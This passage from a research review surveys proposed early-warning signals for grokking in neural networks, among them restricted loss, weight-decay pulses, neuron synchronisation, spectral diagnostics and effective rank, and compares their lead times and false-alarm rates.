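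The pattern has equal numbers of positive and negative entries, so $\bar L$ cancels out of $s$, which leaves

$$\frac{s}{48} = \frac{1}{2304}\sum_{i,j}(-1)^{i+j}L_{ij}$$

Restricted loss can fall early if the network's average margin over the whole grid of input pairs favours the correct answer, even while large errors on individual pairs keep the test loss high.

The filter comes from the rule itself, so a researcher could compute both losses at any point during training. But in the four runs Lin and Wang examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. They evaluated the networks every 25 epochs during the plateau, so the lead was about two measurements. Excluded loss kept falling and rose again only around the time of generalisation.

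Two measures in the style of Barak and colleagues did no better. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training. The checkerboard's share of the activity in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until the network was about to generalise.

### Short changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang also looked for hidden change by disturbing the training and measuring the effect on when the network generalised. They saved the full training state every 25 epochs along the plateau and trained ten copies from each saved state. In each copy they raised or lowered the weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25 for 500 epochs, restored it, and continued training. For parity matching, where the normal weight decay was 5, these were changes of only 1% to 5%.

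In the example run, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375. Pulses of higher or lower weight decay before about epoch 5,000 changed the time of generalisation in no consistent order. Beginning around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, stronger increases consistently led to earlier generalisation, and stronger decreases to later generalisation. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% test accuracy, while its accuracy was still at chance.

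To combine runs, Lin and Wang measured how close the effects of five doses came to a straight line. Their starting point was $R^2$, the share of the variation that a line explains. Five effects in random order give an average $R^2$ of 1/4, so they rescaled it:

$$R^2_{\text{corr}} = \frac{R^2 - 1/4}{1 - 1/4}$$

The value is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect line. Averaged over 30 parity-matching runs, it rose along the plateau, approaching 1 near the end.

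The dose ordering appeared before generalisation in both repeats of the experiment, one on sparse parity with three relevant signs out of 50 and the other on addition modulo 67.

| Task | Runs screened | Runs that qualified | Runs analysed | Continued copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | 1,000 | 105 | 30 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity | 508 | 24 | 24 | 89,750 |
| Addition modulo 67 | No screening | – | 16 | 68,320 |
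| Total | | | 70 | 239,260 |

The parity-matching result is limited evidence about training in general because the runs were selected. Only 177 of the 1,000 runs ended with at least 95% test accuracy. To qualify, a run also needed a gap of at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training data and reaching 60% test accuracy, and a rise in test accuracy from 55% to 75% in under 1,000 epochs. Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 of the 105 runs that qualified. The modular-addition runs were not screened this way and gave especially consistent results, so selection alone doesn't explain the dose ordering.

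The size of the weights does not explain the change in parity matching. During the plateau, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fitted the training data. Changes in the norm were also almost uncorrelated with changes in the dose ordering (median correlation −0.03 across the 30 runs). In the other two tasks, the norm shrank more clearly before generalisation.

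Late pulses affected the timing of generalisation more than the solution the network reached. Lin and Wang took the disturbed and undisturbed networks when each first reached 95% test accuracy, then measured test loss at 51 evenly spaced points on the straight line between their weights. After early pulses, the loss often rose along the line, so a barrier separated the two solutions. The barrier almost disappeared after late pulses.

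Lin and Wang tested whether late pulses leave less time for the networks to drift apart. They compared pulses that started only 500 epochs apart in three runs and followed the networks for several thousand epochs. The networks with the earlier pulses took visibly different paths, while those with the later ones largely stayed together, which makes lack of time a less likely explanation.

The pulse method is no more useful for advance warning than the original losses. To find out whether the effects are ordered at epoch 5,000, a researcher has to train ten copies until they generalise, and by then the original run would have generalised too. The method also gives no information about networks that never generalise, because they have no generalisation time to bring forward or delay.

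The lead of 4,000 epochs isn't directly comparable with the lead of 50 epochs for restricted loss, because Lin and Wang measured the first back from when test accuracy reached 90% and the second back from when test loss first fell.

### Why the lead might differ between tasks

Lin and Wang did not test why restricted loss gives so little notice in parity matching, so any explanation is conjecture.

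The two plateaus may involve different processes. In modular addition, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, which fits the idea that weight decay was gradually replacing memorised answers with a rule. Lin and Wang suggest that in parity matching, the shrinkage from weight decay and the growth from training updates roughly balanced until shortly before generalisation. If the network wasn't yet replacing one solution with another, there was no such change for restricted loss to measure.

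The form of the rule may also affect how much warning a progress measure gives. Fourier multiplication adds up several waves, each of which increases the correct answer's lead, so a partly learned rule already affects the logits. The checkerboard is a single pattern, the product of the two numbers' parities, so computing each parity doesn't improve the output until the network combines them. Lin and Wang report only the combined pattern, so the separate parities could have formed in the hidden layers much earlier.

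Selection could also have shortened the lead, because requiring a sharp rise in test accuracy excludes gradual runs, where restricted loss might have moved sooner. Computing restricted loss for the 16 modular-addition runs would help separate these explanations, because those runs were not screened and used a task where the original measure gave a long lead.

### A lead that memorisation beats

Other researchers have proposed signals specifically for detecting grokking early. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) tracks whether neurons share a frequency. For each neuron, the method averages the activity over all questions with the same answer and finds the wave that best fits how the average changes from answer to answer. For groups where the order of operations matters, it uses the group's representations instead of waves. The score is the share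 of neurons best fitted by the most common wave, rescaled so that an even split across waves scores 0 and a single wave for all neurons scores 1. Under the stricter of two rules, a network counts as synchronised once its score reaches 0.5 and stays there for 500 steps.

This method doesn't need the finished network, since any wave can turn out to be the most common, but it depends heavily on knowing the task's structure. For modular multiplication, Sivasankar listed the same answers in discrete-logarithm order (which turns multiplication into addition), in numerical order and in random orders. In discrete-logarithm order, 49 of 60 networks synchronised before generalising, but only 2 did so in numerical order and 2 in random orders, so a researcher using the wrong order would have had almost no warning.

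A more general problem is that many things happen before grokking. Sivasankar trained 180 two-layer transformers on nine tasks, and 179 of them grokked. In all 179, training accuracy reached 99% before the network generalised, and on average it did so before synchronisation. A signal could therefore appear reliably and long before grokking just because it responds to memorisation.

Synchronisation was also a poor guide to timing. The rank correlation between when a network synchronised and when it generalised was 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two events varied more than the time of generalisation, so counting forward from synchronisation would have predicted generalisation no better than using the average time for the task. Only one network failed to grok, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

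An earlier version of the paper called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of circuit formation. Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims. The evidence for causation came from changing the weight decay after synchronisation, which did not alter synchronisation itself.

### False alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms alongside lead times. At every step of training on modular addition, they record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples. They summarise these values with 19 percentiles and fit a linear model to how the percentiles move over a short window. The signal is the linear model's error, which grows when the network's outputs start changing in a way the linear model can't reproduce. Computing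 it requires neither the rule nor any test data.

The main rule raises an alarm when the error exceeds ten times the run's baseline for two windows in a row. The test of this rule used new seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
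| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

With the main rule, four of the ten alarms were correct. Flagging runs at random would have been right 29% of the time, so an alarm adds some information but not much. The median lead is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs and raised no false alarms, so the threshold doesn't transfer reliably.

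The signal does better as a ranking, placing a grokking run above a non-grokking one about 93% of the time. On a different pool of 22 runs, with a different scoring method, the total weight norm scored 98% and the new signal only 41%. Wang and colleagues therefore present the signal as a way to find the part of training where the outputs are being reorganised, not as a replacement for the norm in predicting which runs will grok.

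Even a correct alarm has to improve on a simple guess about timing. In Wang and colleagues' initial set of runs, networks with a weight decay of 1 generalised at step 3,398 on average, give or take 361. Anyone who knew this could have estimated the time for a similar run without an alarm. In ten runs, Wang and colleagues also tried halving the learning rate when the signal rose. This produced no reliable speed-up, and one run failed.

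Signals based on geometry have similar gaps. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) divides the distance between groups of inputs with different answers by the spread within each group, both measured in the network's second-to-last layer, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its baseline. The paper reports leads of 9% to 73% of the training budget on modular arithmetic and shuffles of five objects. These percentages are hard to compare between experiments, because doubling the budget halves the percentage for the same lead in steps. The leads also don't show how often the ratio would cross the threshold in a network that never generalises.

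Some signals change even in networks that don't grok. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks the spectral entropy of a network's representation, which falls as the representation concentrates into fewer directions. In five transformer runs, entropy fell as Fourier structure grew before grokking, with an average correlation of −0.82 between the two. But entropy could also fall without grokking in an MLP in the same study, and the MLP ended training with almost no Fourier structure.

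Curvature measures have the same weakness. The commutator defect measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order, which reflects how sharply the loss surface curves. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) presents it as an early-warning signal on two language-like tasks, translating commands into actions and checking nested brackets. A warning is recorded when the defect exceeds both ten times its baseline and a fixed minimum of 20. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that the defect can grow tens of thousands of steps before accuracy improves, but that it also grew in runs without weight decay and on operations that the network never learned to generalise. A rising defect can therefore show that training is still changing the network, but not that the network will grok.

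### When is a network finished?

A related question is whether a measurement taken at the moment of generalisation describes the finished network. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a measurement audit from July 2026, tested this for effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a table of weights uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the directions (the table's singular values), then

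$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10, and a single direction gives 1.

Truong trained two-layer MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for up to 200,000 steps, holding the total weight norm at one of several levels, with six seeds per level. When test accuracy reached 90%, the effective rank of the embedding was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, the rank fell from about 50 to about 7. After generalisation, 90% of the remaining fall took a median of 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication. The effect was smaller in transformers, where the rank was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

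Measuring the rank too early can also hide differences between networks. At two neighbouring norm levels, the effective rank was 46 and 48 when the networks generalised, but 42 and 12 at the end of training.

The audit did not test any early detectors and gives no false-alarm rates, so it neither supports nor undermines the claims about advance warning. Truong contrasts the late fall in rank with an average lead of about 1,700 steps for synchronisation, but that figure comes from a paper that Sivasankar has since revised, and the new version does not rely on it.

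On modular addition, Truong first tested five norm levels and found a correlation of 0.95 between the norm level and the time at which the rank settled. With nine levels, the correlation fell to 0.29. A formula for lead time fitted to a handful of runs could similarly fail when more runs are added.

Truong warns that a Fourier analysis done at the moment of generalisation may describe a network that is still changing, which matters when choosing key frequencies, although Truong's audit measured rank, not frequencies. A network can also change after a long flat stretch. In some MLPs, the effective rank stayed near 22 after generalisation and then dropped to about 4. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs, about 26,000 beyond the end of cleanup, so their list of key frequencies is less exposed to this problem. A researcher who stops training as soon as test accuracy is high should check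 that the key frequencies have stopped changing before applying them to earlier checkpoints.
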